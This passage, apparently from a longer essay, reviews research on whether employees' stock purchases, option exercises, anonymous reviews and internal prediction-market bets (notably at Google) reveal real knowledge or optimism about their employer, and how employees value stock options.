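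Not every active purchase shows optimism, though. March's joiners put 27% of their match into employer stock but only 20% of their own contributions. A dollar of stock earns the same return in either account, so beliefs about the company can't explain the difference. Employees who could still lose the match by leaving were no more likely to favour employer stock in the match, which counts against one explanation considered in the earlier draft, that employees gamble more freely with money that feels like a gift. The draft also suggests reciprocity, a motive that Pendleton and Robinson found among British employees.

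## Purchase plans and option exercises: do employees know something?

Employees who buy their employer's stock may be right to be optimistic about it. If companies whose staff buy heavily later outperform those whose staff don't, some of that optimism reflects knowledge rather than bias. Benartzi and Cohen found no such pattern in 401(k) contributions, but other researchers have found it in purchase plans, option exercises and anonymous reviews.

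### How the test works

Researchers rank companies by how much stock their employees have bought, divide them into groups, and calculate what an investor would have earned by holding each group afterwards. They measure returns after the purchases because a rising price could itself attract buyers, which would look like foresight if the two periods overlapped.

A difference in raw returns isn't enough. Employees might buy most at small, fast-growing companies, whose stocks can do better or worse than others for reasons unrelated to what the staff know. The usual correction is to fit each group's monthly returns to an equation:

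return − safe rate = α + β·(market return − safe rate) + s·(small − large) + h·(cheap − expensive) + error

The last two brackets are the gaps in return between small and large companies, and between stocks that are cheap and expensive relative to book value. Alpha (α) is the average return that these three factors can't explain. Researchers then compare alpha between the groups with the most and the least employee buying.

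### Stock bought at a discount

Babenko and Sen (2016), in *Do Nonexecutive Employees Have Valuable Information?*, applied this test to employee stock purchase plans. Companies in the top quarter for purchases beat those in the bottom quarter by 10% in the year after purchase.

An earlier version, *Do non-executive employees have information?* (2010), used the annual reports of 411 large and medium-sized US companies for 2002 to 2007. The companies were sorted each June into four equal groups by the shares issued to employees through the plan, as a fraction of all the company's shares, and each group was tracked until the following June. Alpha was 0.70% a month in the top group and −0.05% in the bottom one, a difference of about 9% a year. The middle groups were out of order, with 0.46% a month for the second-lowest and 0.18% for the second-highest.

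It is surprising that these purchases predict anything, because employees don't need to be optimistic about the stock to make them. Most plans take 15% off the price, and about 70% of them apply the discount to the price at the start or end of the offering period, whichever is lower. If the stock falls from $20 to $16, the employee pays $13.60 for a share worth $16. If it rises to $30 instead, the employee pays $17. An employee who can sell immediately makes at least 17.6%.

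Employees' beliefs about the company matter more when they can't sell their shares immediately. About a quarter of the plans restricted resale, and Babenko and Sen found that purchases predicted returns better in these plans. Purchases predicted returns less well where employees could use exchange-traded options to protect themselves against a fall in the stock. They were more informative at smaller companies and those with fewer analysts, where outsiders know less. Purchases predicted returns in plans open to all staff but not in the others, which companies mostly offer to top management, so executives' purchases probably don't explain the result.

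Other differences between companies might explain the result. About 80% of the variation in participation came from lasting differences between companies, so many of the same companies must have been in the top quarter year after year. If they had some other advantage in that period, its effect would look like employees' knowledge in this test. Babenko and Sen checked for this by splitting the sample by how much participation varied over time. The estimated effect was 0.30 where it varied a lot and 0.14 where it varied little, and only the first was statistically significant. But the difference between the two estimates is about as large as its standard error, so the check is largely inconclusive.

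Purchases also depend on whether employees notice a good offer. According to *Money Left on the Table*, the average employee could gain $3,079 a year from a purchase plan, but only 30% take part. Those who do are better educated, more familiar with stocks and less short of cash. A company can therefore rank highly for employee purchases because its staff are financially sophisticated, even if they are no more optimistic about their employer than staff elsewhere.

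Companies with more employee buying were less likely to restate their accounts later or to end a run of rising earnings, and more likely to become takeover targets. A one-standard-deviation increase in participation raised the chance of becoming a target by up to one percentage point, from a base of 2%. Ordinary staff could plausibly pick up hints of all three events at work.

### Cashing in options

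Researchers can use the timing of option exercises to test whether employees know something about their company's prospects. An employee who can buy at $10 when the stock trades at $30 can exercise the option and sell the share for a $20 profit, or wait in the hope of a larger one. An employee who expects bad news has a reason to exercise sooner.

Huddart and Lang (2003), in *Information distribution within firms*, studied option exercises by more than 50,000 employees at seven companies. After adjusting for other influences on exercise, they found that returns over the next six months were 10% higher when exercise was low than when it was high. Junior employees' decisions were at least as informative as senior employees'. CFO's *What's the Buzz?* (2001) adds that companies don't have to disclose this information, which may be why investors hadn't already acted on it.

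The study covered only seven companies, which is a small sample regardless of how many people they employ. Kasznik (2003), in *Discussion of Information distribution within firms*, also objected that the study never identified the private information that employees were supposedly using. He thought this especially important because the finding that senior staff knew no more than junior staff was so surprising.

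This test mostly measures timing. Suppose employees are always too optimistic about their company, but slightly less so when business is getting worse. They will exercise more options before bad periods than before good ones, so their exercises will predict returns even though they are too optimistic throughout.

### Bets on specific news

Vacca (2026), in *Insider trading with options*, answers much of Kasznik's objection with data from Finland, where employees can buy options on their own company's stock on the open market. Buying these options is a strong bet because they gain or lose proportionally more than the stock. Vacca found 4,091 purchases by 890 employees at 43 companies.

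In the week after a purchase, the stock beat the market by an average of 0.64%. For purchases in the week before an earnings announcement, the figure was about 1.5%, and ordinary employees made 281 of those 332 purchases. Employees also made 142 purchases in the days before the stock jumped more than 10%, compared with 68 before it fell by that much. When employees bought options on unrelated companies, those stocks beat the market by only 0.04%. Former employees who bet on their old company did slightly worse than the market.

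The buyers weren't consistently right, though. The median purchase beat the market by just 0.09%, so nearly half did worse than the market. Only about 2% of the employees Vacca could identify made any such purchase, and Finnish law bans trading on important inside information. The study is good evidence that some ordinary employees know things that investors don't, but it doesn't show whether the other 98% judged their company accurately.

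### Knowing the industry doesn't seem to help

If work experience makes people better investors, it should also help them pick stocks in their own industry. Døskeland and Hvide (2011), in *Do Individual Investors Have Asymmetric Information Based on Work Experience?*, tested this with the trades of all individual investors in Norway from 1996 to 2005. They left out the stock of current and former employers, partly because employer matches and tax breaks affect those holdings.

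The average investor still had 11% of their stock portfolio in the industry they worked in, about 7 percentage points more than that industry's share of the market. This is risky for the same reason as holding employer stock, and it didn't earn them higher returns. In the month after purchase, stocks from the investor's own industry trailed similar stocks from other industries by 1.28%. Over a year, their estimated alpha was about −5%, although this wasn't statistically significant. Investors with at least 16 years of education did no better.

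Døskeland and Hvide think overconfidence is the most likely explanation. Their results are consistent with the studies of purchase plans and options, because an oil worker may know that a particular well has failed without being able to tell which other oil companies are underpriced. Alpha Architect's *Insider Trading by Executives Below the Top* describes a study that found the same contrast. Executives and other employees profited from trading their own company's stock, but executives' trades in the rest of their industry generally lost money. But the Norwegian investors show that people can feel well informed, and trade on that feeling, when they know nothing useful. Employees could easily make the same mistake about their own company, where some of what they know is useful but it is hard to tell which part.

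### Retirement accounts

Holdings in 401(k) plans do not suggest that employees can predict how their company will perform. BenefitsPRO's *Survey* (2013) describes an analysis by David Blanchett of Morningstar, in which companies with more employer stock in their plans tended to do worse than their peers in the following year.

PLANADVISER's *Company Stock Hurting the Bottom Line?* gives the slope as −7.5%, so moving from a plan with no employer stock to one with only employer stock would lower the expected return by 7.5 percentage points relative to the market. A plan with half its assets in the stock would trail by 3.75 points, the figure also given in NCEO's *Employer Stock in 401(k) Plans Associated with Poorer Company Performance*. NCEO, which researches employee ownership, also reports a 7.7% probability that the result was due to chance, which narrowly misses the usual 5% standard.

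Blanchett attributed most of the shortfall to the kind of company involved. Companies with a lot of employer stock in their plans tended to be large and to have betas below 1, so they gained less than others when the market rose. Investors should expect a lower return from a stock with less market risk, and accepting that lower return isn't a mistake. BenefitsPRO says that these companies also did worse after an adjustment for risk, but their size might explain that.

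These employees would have been overinvested even if the shortfall weren't real. By the formula from the first section, someone with half of their wealth in the stock needs it to beat the market by about 10 percentage points a year. Blanchett's estimate is nearly 14 points below that, and even a return equal to the market's would be about 10 points too low.

### What employees write anonymously

Glassdoor, a website where people review their employers anonymously, lets researchers study employees' opinions without inferring them from trades. Since 2012 it has asked reviewers whether they expect business to get better, get worse or stay the same over the next six months. Huang, Li and Markov (2018) found in *What Do Employees Know?* that the average answer helped predict a company's operating performance, even after controlling for accounting data. It predicted bad news better than good news,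 but it predicted stock returns only at companies that analysts and investors mostly ignored. The answers of full-time and long-serving employees were more informative, according to FIU Business' *Are Online Employee Posts Solid Performance Indicators?*.

Employees also seem to know things that their own top managers don't. Huang, Li and Markov (2019), in *The Information Asymmetry between Top Management and Rank-and-File Employees*, compared 91,978 employee predictions with the earnings forecasts of management at 994 companies. Their reasoning treats earnings as the sum of many independent pieces of news of equal size. Employees alone know E of these pieces, and both groups know another C. A regression of management's forecast errors on employees' forecasts then has a slope of

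E/(E + C)

The slope relating employees' outlook to how far companies beat management's forecasts represents the proportion of employees' knowledge that management lacks. It would be zero if managers knew everything employees knew. In the data it was positive, so companies with more hopeful employees tended to beat the forecasts. Managers' personal trades didn't reflect what employees knew either, which suggests that managers lacked this knowledge rather than kept it out of their forecasts.

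In *Crowdsourced employer reviews and stock returns*, Green, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied changes in employees' overall ratings of their companies, from one to five stars. They had more than a million reviews and matched 1,238 listed companies to financial data. Over the next quarter, stocks of the fifth of companies whose ratings improved most returned 0.74% a month more than those of the fifth whose ratings fell most. When each company was weighted equally, the difference in alpha was 0.88%. At the car-parts retailer AutoZone, for example, the rating rose by 0.8 stars in the third quarter of 2013. In the next quarter, the company's earnings beat expectations and its stock returned 12.6%.

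The effect came from current employees' reviews, not former employees', and it faded after a quarter. Ratings of senior management and career opportunities predicted returns, but ratings of work-life balance did not. We would expect this pattern if staff were noticing changes in the business.

There is some reason to doubt the size of the effect. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.24 stars, and a company needed only 15 reviews a quarter to enter the sample. With 15 reviews in each of two quarters, chance alone would give the change in a company's average rating a standard deviation of 0.45 stars, as large as the one observed across the sample. Companies with more reviews would have less noise, but many of the companies in the top and bottom fifths probably got there partly by luck. Lou (2022), in *Two Essays on Firm Value and Hedge Funds' Activism Impact*, also used Glassdoor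 data and found the opposite, that companies with falling satisfaction did better. By contrast, CAIA, an association for investment professionals, describes a study of the outlook question from 2012 to 2016 that found a gap of 0.61 to 0.71% a month. That study's data overlap heavily with those of Green and colleagues, so its support is only partly independent.

### Recent decisions predict better than old ones

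Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from how recent the measured decisions are. A 401(k) balance mostly reflects old decisions, so it is weak evidence of what employees know today, whereas exercising an option or writing a review reflects a recent judgment. Green and colleagues found that changes in employees' ratings of their companies predicted stock returns much better than the level of the ratings did, presumably because investors already know which companies are good places to work.

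People also act on what they know when they make the high-stakes decision to change jobs. *Information dispersion across employees and stock returns* reports that the arrivals and departures of ordinary employees predict abnormal returns.

Purchase plans fit this pattern less well. Employees can change their decision every few months, but most of the variation in participation comes from lasting differences between companies. Among the positive results, Babenko and Sen's is therefore the most likely to reflect something other than new information.

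### The right order and the wrong level

All the positive results concern which companies, or which months, do better than others. None of these tests measures calibration, which is whether forecasts match outcomes on average, so employees could rank companies or months correctly and still expect too much from all of them.

Suppose the employees of four companies forecast how much their employer's stock will beat the market each year, and every forecast is 10 percentage points too high. They invest according to these forecasts, using the formula w = a/(g·v) with the usual g = 2 and v = 0.0972.

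| Company | Employees' forecast | True expected figure | Share of wealth in the stock | Share the true figure justifies | Annual effect compared with holding none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +4 points | −6 points | 21% | 0% | −1.6 points |
| B | +8 points | −2 points | 41% | 0% | −2.5 points |
| C | +12 points | +2 points | 62% | 10% | −2.5 points |
| D | +16 points | +6 points | 82% | 31% | −1.6 points |

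An investor who buys D and bets against A can expect to make 12 points a year, close to the 10% that Babenko and Sen found. The profit would be the same if every forecast were correct, because the 10 points added to every forecast cancel out when we subtract one company's forecast from another's. They also leave the slope in the study of management forecasts unchanged, since adding a constant to every employee's forecast doesn't change the forecasts' variance or their covariance with anything else.

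After allowing for risk, all the employees are worse off than if they held none of the stock, even those at D, who work for an excellent company and correctly rank it first. With these formulas, investing on a forecast is better than holding none of the stock only if the forecast is less than twice the true figure, and D's employees expect 16 points when the true figure is 6. An outside investor who sees all four forecasts can notice that they average 10 points, though the average company can't beat the market, and subtract 10 from each, but an employee who sees only their own company's forecast can't make that correction.

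Averaging many employees' forecasts improves the ranking but doesn't remove their shared optimism. Suppose each forecast also contains a personal error with a standard deviation of 30 points, which makes one employee's opinion nearly useless. Averaging 400 forecasts reduces that error to 1.5 points, and the averages rank the four companies correctly about nine times in ten. The extra 10 points remain because every employee shares them.

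Pooling works less well if colleagues copy each other's mistakes. *Learning from Coworkers* found that employees were more likely to join a purchase plan when their coworkers did. If the errors of any two colleagues have a correlation of 0.1, the error in the average of 400 is about 9.6 points instead of 1.5. Asking more people barely reduces it. The averages would then rank two neighbouring companies in the table correctly only about six times in ten.

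There is less evidence on how optimistic employees are. The average outlook score that Green and colleagues report for Glassdoor implies that the share of reviewers who expected their company's outlook to improve was about 18 percentage points higher than the share who expected it to get worse. Reviewers didn't say how much better or worse they expected things to get, so their forecasts could have been accurate or too optimistic. The financial results are easier to interpret. Vacca cites an estimate that employees in Taiwan lost about 5% a year by investing heavily in their employer's stock instead of diversifying, so whatever they knew about their companies didn't justify holding so much of the stock.

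## Google's internal prediction markets: staff forecasts checked against outcomes

An internal prediction market can test whether employees expect too much of their employer, because it produces numerical forecasts that can be checked against outcomes. Employees trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if a stated event happens, such as the company launching a product by the end of the quarter, and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who gives the event a 70% chance should be willing to pay up to 70 cents for a contract that pays a dollar, so the price is roughly the probability traders give the event. If contracts on good news for the company cost 70 cents but pay out much less than 70% of the time, the traders were too optimistic. This is more direct evidence of optimism than employees' stock holdings, which may owe more to inertia or loyalty.

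Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, studied Google's internal prediction market, the largest inside any company they knew of. Cowgill had helped create it as a Google employee. Between April 2005 and September 2007, 1,463 employees made 70,706 trades on 270 questions. In a 2013 draft of *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared Google's market with those at Ford and Koch Industries, which makes fuels, chemicals and other basic materials. The published version (2015) calls Koch "Firm X".

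### One contract

Google gave each participant the same amount of play money, called Goobles, at the start of every quarter. Each question had two to five possible answers, and a contract on the correct one paid 1 Gooble. At the end of the quarter, Google converted Goobles into raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 in total, or about $25 to $100 per active trader.

Suppose contracts on projects finishing on time trade at 0.70, but only 55% of such projects do. An employee who buys one contract on each of 100 projects pays 70 Goobles and gets back 55 on average, a loss of 21%.

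A sceptical colleague can profit when a "yes" contract sells for 0.70 Goobles but pays out only 55% of the time. Google's traders couldn't sell contracts they didn't own, but they could buy a "yes" and a "no" contract together for 1 Gooble, then sell the "yes" for 0.70. The "no" then costs them 0.30 and pays 1 Gooble 45% of the time, for an average profit of 0.15, or 50%. As sceptics sell, the price of "yes" falls. At 0.60 their average profit is only 0.05 on an outlay of 0.40, and at 0.55 it is zero.

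In theory, a few sceptics can correct many optimists, but sceptics at Google had little incentive to do so. If a trader's starting Goobles were worth $50 in expected prizes, betting them all on one of these "no" contracts would add $25 on average but lose everything 55% of the time.

One failed project doesn't show that a forecast of 0.70 was too high, since 30% of such projects should fail even if the forecast is accurate. A 15-point gap between forecasts and outcomes becomes statistically significant only with about 36 independent contracts. Google's market had 38 questions about finishing projects on schedule, but they weren't fully independent, because a project that is late in one quarter may well be late in the next.

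### How optimistic the prices were

The researchers could tell which answer was best for Google on 157 of the 270 questions. The rest included "fun" questions, such as how critics would rate a Star Wars film, which Google added to attract traders. On those 157 questions, the best outcome for Google was overpriced by about 10 percentage points compared with a neutral one. When a question had only two answers, the one better for Google traded at an average of 46% but came true 20% of the time. These averages count every trade equally, so they mostly reflect the questions that people traded most.

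Many of the questions asked whether Google would meet its official quarterly goals. Google advised staff to set goals that they would meet 65% of the time. The two-answer questions weren't all about these goals, but if they were typical, traders gave the goals only a 46% chance of being met. Employees were therefore sceptical of management's targets but still much too optimistic.

Their optimism varied a lot by topic, as the results from Cowgill and Zitzewitz show.

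| Topic | Questions | Pricing of the best outcome for Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finishing projects on schedule | 38 | 24 points too high |
| Product quality | 22 | 9 points too high (not statistically significant) |
| Demand for Google's products | 51 | 4 points too high (not statistically significant) |
| News from outside the company | 42 | 11 points too low |

Employees were most optimistic about the things they controlled and rather pessimistic about the outside world. However, the questions also differed in form. Questions about demand usually offered five ranges that an expert had chosen to be equally likely, so each range should have started at about 20%. Traders who knew nothing could do fairly well by staying near that figure. Questions about deadlines usually had two answers and no such guide. Employees may therefore have been just as inclined to overestimate demand, but done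 so less because of the expert's ranges.

Bad luck with projects could also make reasonable forecasts look too optimistic, but that seems unlikely given how well Google did overall. Its stock price more than tripled during the study, and most of the rise came in 2005, when prices in the internal market were most optimistic.

The rise in Google's stock limits what we can learn from these forecasts about overinvestment. An employee who wrongly expected every project to finish on time would still have done very well by holding the stock. Google didn't run a market on the stock itself and, to avoid creating inside information, left out the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. Forecasts of those goals would have been the most useful for judging whether employees were right to hold the stock.

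### Who was optimistic, and when

Newer employees took more optimistic positions than those who had been at Google longer. Most new hires at the time came straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that these employees may have mistaken goals for forecasts. The effect was strongest for questions about deadlines and demand, which supports this explanation.

Friends of a project's team members also traded optimistically on it. The estimate for the team members was similar but less precise, so it could be due to chance. Together, the two groups made about 10% of trades. Engineers and staff at the two largest offices tended to earn higher returns, apparently because they knew Google well but mostly weren't betting on their own projects.

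The optimism also rose and fell with Google's stock. After a day on which the stock rose 2%, contracts on good outcomes were 3 to 4 points more overpriced than usual, and the effect was gone a day later. Good news about the company can't easily explain this, because the researchers measured overpricing against actual outcomes. If the news had made projects more likely to succeed, more of the contracts would have paid out. Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute the effect to company-wide mood swings. Such swings would be a disadvantage for employees who own the stock, since they would feel best about the company just after its shares had become more expensive.

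Opinions also spread among employees who sat near each other. Cowgill and colleagues had the exact position of employees' desks and found that people within a few feet of each other tended to make the same bets. An employee was 12 to 20% more likely to be the buyer in a trade if a colleague ten feet away already held the contract. Colleagues on different floors of the same building traded no more alike than colleagues in different cities. Professional contacts also traded alike, but friendship made no clear difference.

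Google moved its US employees about every 90 days, which made it possible to test whether neighbours came to trade alike or Google had seated like-minded people together. Employees' trades resembled those of their current and recent neighbours, but not those of people who would sit near them three months later, so the similarity probably developed after they sat together. The study doesn't show whether neighbours passed on good information or mistakes. Mistakes they shared would stay in the price however many people traded, just as they would in an average of forecasts.

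### Did traders learn?

Cowgill and Zitzewitz estimate that the overpricing of good outcomes started at about 21 points and essentially disappeared by the end of the study. The same conclusion appears in the published introduction, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015). The overpricing fell unevenly. Cowgill and colleagues report 21 points in 2005, 3 in 2006 and 9 in 2007. The last figure has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so substantial optimism could have remained.

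The market's optimism could also have fallen without employees becoming less optimistic. Only 36% of those who traded in one quarter traded in the next, and the ones who had done well were more likely to return. Traders with good past returns tended to bet against good outcomes, but the number of trades a Google trader had made had no clear effect on their optimism. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from optimists who lost their Goobles and stopped trading, but presumably kept working at Google with the same opinion of its projects.

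### Ford, Koch and the experts

Ford invited employees in marketing, engineering and design to forecast weekly sales of six vehicle lines in a prediction market, and 78 of these forecasts could be compared with those of its professional forecaster. The market's typical miss was about 14% smaller, and there was a 10% probability of a difference that large arising by chance. People usually quote the reduction in mean squared error (the average of the squared misses), which was about 25%, but squaring makes the improvement sound larger than it is.

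At Google, the market's squared error was 27% lower than that of the product managers who had chosen the ranges for questions about demand, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the managers may have put less effort into choosing ranges than Ford's forecaster put into an official forecast. The comparison also covered only demand, where traders showed little optimism, so it doesn't show whether the market would have beaten a good expert on deadlines, where traders were most optimistic.

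Ford's employees also bet on whether focus groups would like possible new features, such as a vacuum cleaner inside the car. These contracts were overpriced by about 11 points on average. Features that divided the staff traded at middling prices but almost never won over the focus groups. Optimism could explain this, but so could a general preference for buying over selling, because buying was the only way to bet on success at Ford. The data also cover only the first 15 days. The abstract of the 2013 draft lists optimism at both Google and Ford, while the published abstract mentions it only at Google.

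At Koch, 57 employees forecast outside events, such as elections and the price of spandex in China, and showed no consistent optimism. Their squared errors were 8 to 9% lower than those of the experts who had set up the questions. Google's traders also showed no optimism on questions about the outside world. However, Koch's traders were hand-picked and made over 200 trades each on average, so we can't attribute their accuracy to the topics alone.

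### Reasons for caution

Google's traders were volunteers, and only about 5% of employees during the study made a trade. They were more likely than other staff to be programmers, and four times as likely to be on the company's poker email list. They had also been at Google longer than average. Since newer employees were more optimistic, the staff as a whole may have been more optimistic than the traders.

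Unlike a poll, a market price doesn't count every employee equally. One employee wrote a trading program that took part in about half of all trades, often to exploit inconsistent prices. When Cowgill and colleagues gave larger trades more weight, the estimated optimism fell from 10 points to about 4, which is small enough to be due to chance. Whoever made the larger trades was less optimistic than the other traders.

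Some employees may have bought contracts on their own projects to impress management rather than because they expected to win. Google displayed the prices on its internal home page, so buying could advertise a project, and employees risked little because they traded with play money. But advertising doesn't explain why optimism followed the stock price, so at least some of the optimism was probably sincere.

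Employees weren't always optimistic about Google. The company had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for a new project, and traders thought it was unlikely to succeed. One of Google's existing senior executives joked to the whole company about being outraged by the "lack of brown-nosing", then announced changes to the search, and Google made the hire that quarter. Cases like this make optimism harder to measure, because a low price that prompts managers to fix a problem looks too pessimistic afterwards, which hides some of the optimism elsewhere in the data.

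All these outcomes were also at most a few months away. A stock's value depends on profits over many years, and employees get far less feedback on forecasts of those profits than on forecasts of whether a feature will launch by September.

### What happened to the markets

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Google's first market wound down because its founders left and nobody knew what to do with it. Information Transfer Economics (2015) relays an objection from the economist Robin Hanson, a leading advocate of prediction markets, that it is hard to say the markets "worked" when the companies discontinued them. Accurate forecasts may have contributed to such closures. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management shut down or restricted a market after it forecast trouble with a project, and one of those projects became a well-known debacle. They suggest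 that managers may prefer not to correct employees' optimism, because optimistic staff can be more motivated and cheaper to pay.

Google started a second market in 2020. *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud* (Schwarz and Taylor, 2021) reports more than 175,000 predictions by over 10,000 employees on subjects such as COVID-19 and engineering milestones. Employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten saw no sign that executives took much notice of the market, and its most popular use was predicting when staff would have to return to the office. Other organisations, including Microsoft and the CIA, have tried internal markets, but Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* describes all of these trials as small.

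Schwarz and Taylor chart the second market's first 200 probability questions and call the forecasts fairly accurate, but they group the questions by probability, not by whether the event would be good for Google, so the chart doesn't test the finding about optimism. Grouping this way can hide optimism. In the first market's two-answer questions, good outcomes traded at 46% and happened 20% of the time, while bad outcomes traded at 56% and happened 79% of the time. Combined, they traded at 51% and happened 49% of the time, which looks almost perfectly accurate.

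## Stock options and startup shares: how employees value equity they cannot easily sell

Employees who accept stock options in place of some salary are betting real income on their company, whereas Google's traders risked only play money, so the employees' choices should be better evidence of what they believe. But it isn't obvious why companies offer options to ordinary staff, because cash looks better for both sides.

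Suppose a company grants an option that outside investors would buy for $10. The Black-Scholes formula, the usual way to estimate that price, assumes that the holder can trade freely. The employee can't sell the option and already depends on the company for wages, so it might be worth only $6 to them. The company could instead pay the employee $6 in cash, sell the option to an investor for $10 and keep the other $4.

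The obvious justification for giving options to all employees is that options make people work harder. *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?* (Oyer and Schaefer, 2004) tested this with a survey of companies whose option plans covered most of their staff. At one company with more than 10,000 employees, a typical middle manager's options were worth about three years' salary but represented only 0.00011% of the company. A manager who raised the company's value by $1 million would therefore gain about $1.10.

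Oyer and Schaefer then asked what would make these options a sensible incentive. The options would have to lead the manager to produce an extra $63,500 a year through effort the manager would have made for about two cents, while imposing $22,600 a year of risk on the manager. If so little effort could produce so much, the company could surely find a better way to reward it. In their 2001 draft, they conclude that the incentive is trivial for employees below the top executives at any company with about ten or more workers. It could still matter for the first few employees of a startup, whose work can change the company's value.

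Most of the evidence is about well-paid professionals, because few low-paid workers receive options. In a government survey of 1,437 US workplaces, employees who earned less than $35,000 made up two thirds of the workforce but received 1.6% of the value of options granted in 1999. Non-executives who earned more than $75,000 received 61%.

### Selling to optimists

Nittai Bergman and Dirk Jenter proposed in 2007 that companies use options to profit from employees' optimism. If an employee thinks an option worth $10 is worth $14, the company can grant it and cut the employee's salary by $12. The employee expects to gain $2, and the company saves $2.

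An employee who is optimistic about a listed company can buy its shares at the market price, so they have no reason to give up more than that in salary to get them from the company. Bergman and Jenter concluded that optimism isn't enough for the company to profit from paying employees in options. Either employees must prefer its options to the shares on the market, or the market must be overvaluing the shares too. In the second case, the company is paying staff with something it knows or suspects is overpriced.

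Optimists have a reason to prefer options to shares, because optimism raises the expected payoff of an option proportionally more than that of a share. Take an option to buy a $10 share for $10 in four years, and suppose the share's volatility is 50%. Someone who expects the share to return 10% a year should expect an average payoff of about $7.30 from the option, compared with $15.90 for someone who expects 25%. The optimist expects 2.2 times as much from the option, but only 1.7 times as much from the share. Few individuals can buy four-year options on their employer's shares from anyone but the employer.

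Employees of a private company usually can't buy its shares on a market. The sentiment account should apply more strongly to them, since the company is the only seller and optimistic employees have no market price to compare with its offer.

Bergman and Jenter's evidence is indirect. They found that companies relied more on options for ordinary staff when employees were likely to be too optimistic, such as after the stock had risen a lot. This fits Benartzi's finding that employees buy more of their employer's stock after it has done well for a decade. But companies with rising shares may also have more trouble keeping staff from leaving for competitors, which is a reason to grant options even if employees aren't too optimistic.

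A common alternative explanation is that companies pay in options because they are short of cash. In Oyer and Schaefer's sample of 798 listed companies, those with positive cash flow were 22 percentage points less likely to have a broad option plan. But Microsoft granted options widely for years while it had plenty of cash, and an early version of Bergman and Jenter's study found larger grants at companies with more cash. Oyer and Schaefer also point out that a shortage of cash doesn't explain why a company would raise money from its own staff. Middle managers dislike risk more than venture capitalists do and know less about judging new businesses, so they should be a more expensive source of money unless they are also more optimistic.

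### A company full of believers

Oyer and Schaefer call their version of this idea "sorting". People disagree about a company's prospects, and an offer with a lot of options attracts those who are most optimistic. The company benefits because these employees accept less total pay and perhaps also work harder.

To see how optimistic employees would have to be to prefer options to cash, Oyer and Schaefer compared each company's actual package of salary and options with an all-cash package that would cost the company the same. A manager with ordinary risk aversion who expected the stock to return 10% a year would prefer the cash at three of the four companies they describe in detail. But a manager who was fairly tolerant of risk and expected 25% a year would prefer the package with options at 205 of the 216 companies.

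These calculations show which beliefs would make the packages attractive, but they don't measure what employees believed. Still, many employees could easily have expected a 25% return. The survey went out in March 2000, at the peak of the technology boom, and these companies' stocks had returned well over 25% on average in 1999.

Sorting can fill a company with optimists even if the average applicant judges its stock correctly and nobody changes their mind after joining. Suppose 1,000 people consider working there. On average, they correctly expect the stock to match the market, but their individual forecasts vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points a year. If only people who expect the stock to beat the market by at least 10 points accept the offer, about 159 will join, and on average they will expect it to beat the market by 15 points.

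That example is exaggerated, since people also choose jobs for the work, the location and the salary. If belief in the stock accounts for only a quarter of the variation in how attractive people find the offer, and the keenest 159 still join, their average forecast will be nearly 8 points too high. Under the formula and assumptions from the first section, someone with that forecast would put 39% of their wealth into the stock.

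New recruits may then find that all their colleagues expect the company to do well and treat this as independent confirmation, even though much of the agreement comes from the people who disagreed having taken other jobs. Researchers could separate sorting from persuasion by asking applicants for forecasts before they accept or reject an offer, then asking those who joined for new forecasts a year later.

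Accepting options doesn't prove that an employee is optimistic, however, because options may also attract people who don't mind risk, as employer stock seemed to in Kruse and colleagues' survey. Such a person could accept options while judging the odds accurately.

### Explanations that need no optimism

Companies may also use options to keep staff. Options usually vest over several years, so employees who leave early forfeit some of them. A promised cash bonus could do the same, but options also tend to rise in value when competitors are hiring. If an industry booms, a promise of $100,000 in cash may not be enough to keep someone, while options that were worth $100,000 when granted may be worth much more. If the industry slumps, the options lose value, and the company has in effect cut pay without changing salaries.

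Oyer and Schaefer calculated that 134 of the 216 companies could justify their options as a way to retain employees, even if matching a competitor's offer cost nothing beyond the higher salary. They assumed that managers were fairly risk-tolerant and expected an ordinary 10% return. Market salaries would also have to move by roughly $2,000 to $20,000 within a short period, which is plausible in a volatile industry. In their sample of listed companies, broad option plans were more common in volatile industries. After they controlled for industry volatility, the volatility of a company's own stock had no clear relationship with whether it had a broad plan, as the retention theory predicts.

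Hall and Murphy argue in *The Trouble with Stock Options* that companies grant options because boards and managers think they cost less than they do. At the time, US companies could leave most option grants out of their reported expenses. Oyer and Schaefer doubted that this was the only reason. They estimated that, for each middle manager, a typical company would be wasting about $3,000 a year to raise its reported profit by $9,000, and they thought companies that did this would lose out to competitors.

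If either retention or accounting explains most option plans, we can infer little about what employees believe from the fact that the plans exist. To measure those beliefs, researchers need to find out how much employees think the options are worth.

### What employees think their options are worth

Hodge, Rajgopal and Shevlin (2009), in *Do Managers Value Stock Options and Restricted Stock Consistent with Economic Theory?*, surveyed current middle managers and people about to enter management. On average, respondents valued options at more than the Black-Scholes price. They also preferred options to restricted stock (shares that employees must wait to own outright) with the same fair value. Economic theory predicts the opposite of both results for anyone who dislikes risk and has an ordinary view of the company.

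Survey respondents lose nothing by giving a wrong answer, though, and most people don't know how to price an option. Hallock and Olson (2006), in *The Value of Stock Options to Non-Executive Employees*, avoided these problems by studying when employees exercised their options. They used the records of more than 2,000 middle managers who had received options from one large company in the 1990s.

A manager who could make $20 by exercising an option now but waits must value the option at more than $20. Many managers had several grants with different exercise prices, so Hallock and Olson could compare how the same person treated options with different immediate profits. They used these comparisons in a statistical model to estimate the value of waiting. Most of the managers appeared to value their options above the Black-Scholes price.

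This depends heavily on the model. A manager who waits has shown only that they value the option at more than $20, and Black-Scholes might value the same option at $24. A more serious problem is that inertia may have kept these options unexercised, just as it kept matched stock unsold in 401(k) plans. In the model, a manager who never thinks about the options looks like someone who values them highly. The managers also all worked for the same company, in a decade when most stocks rose.

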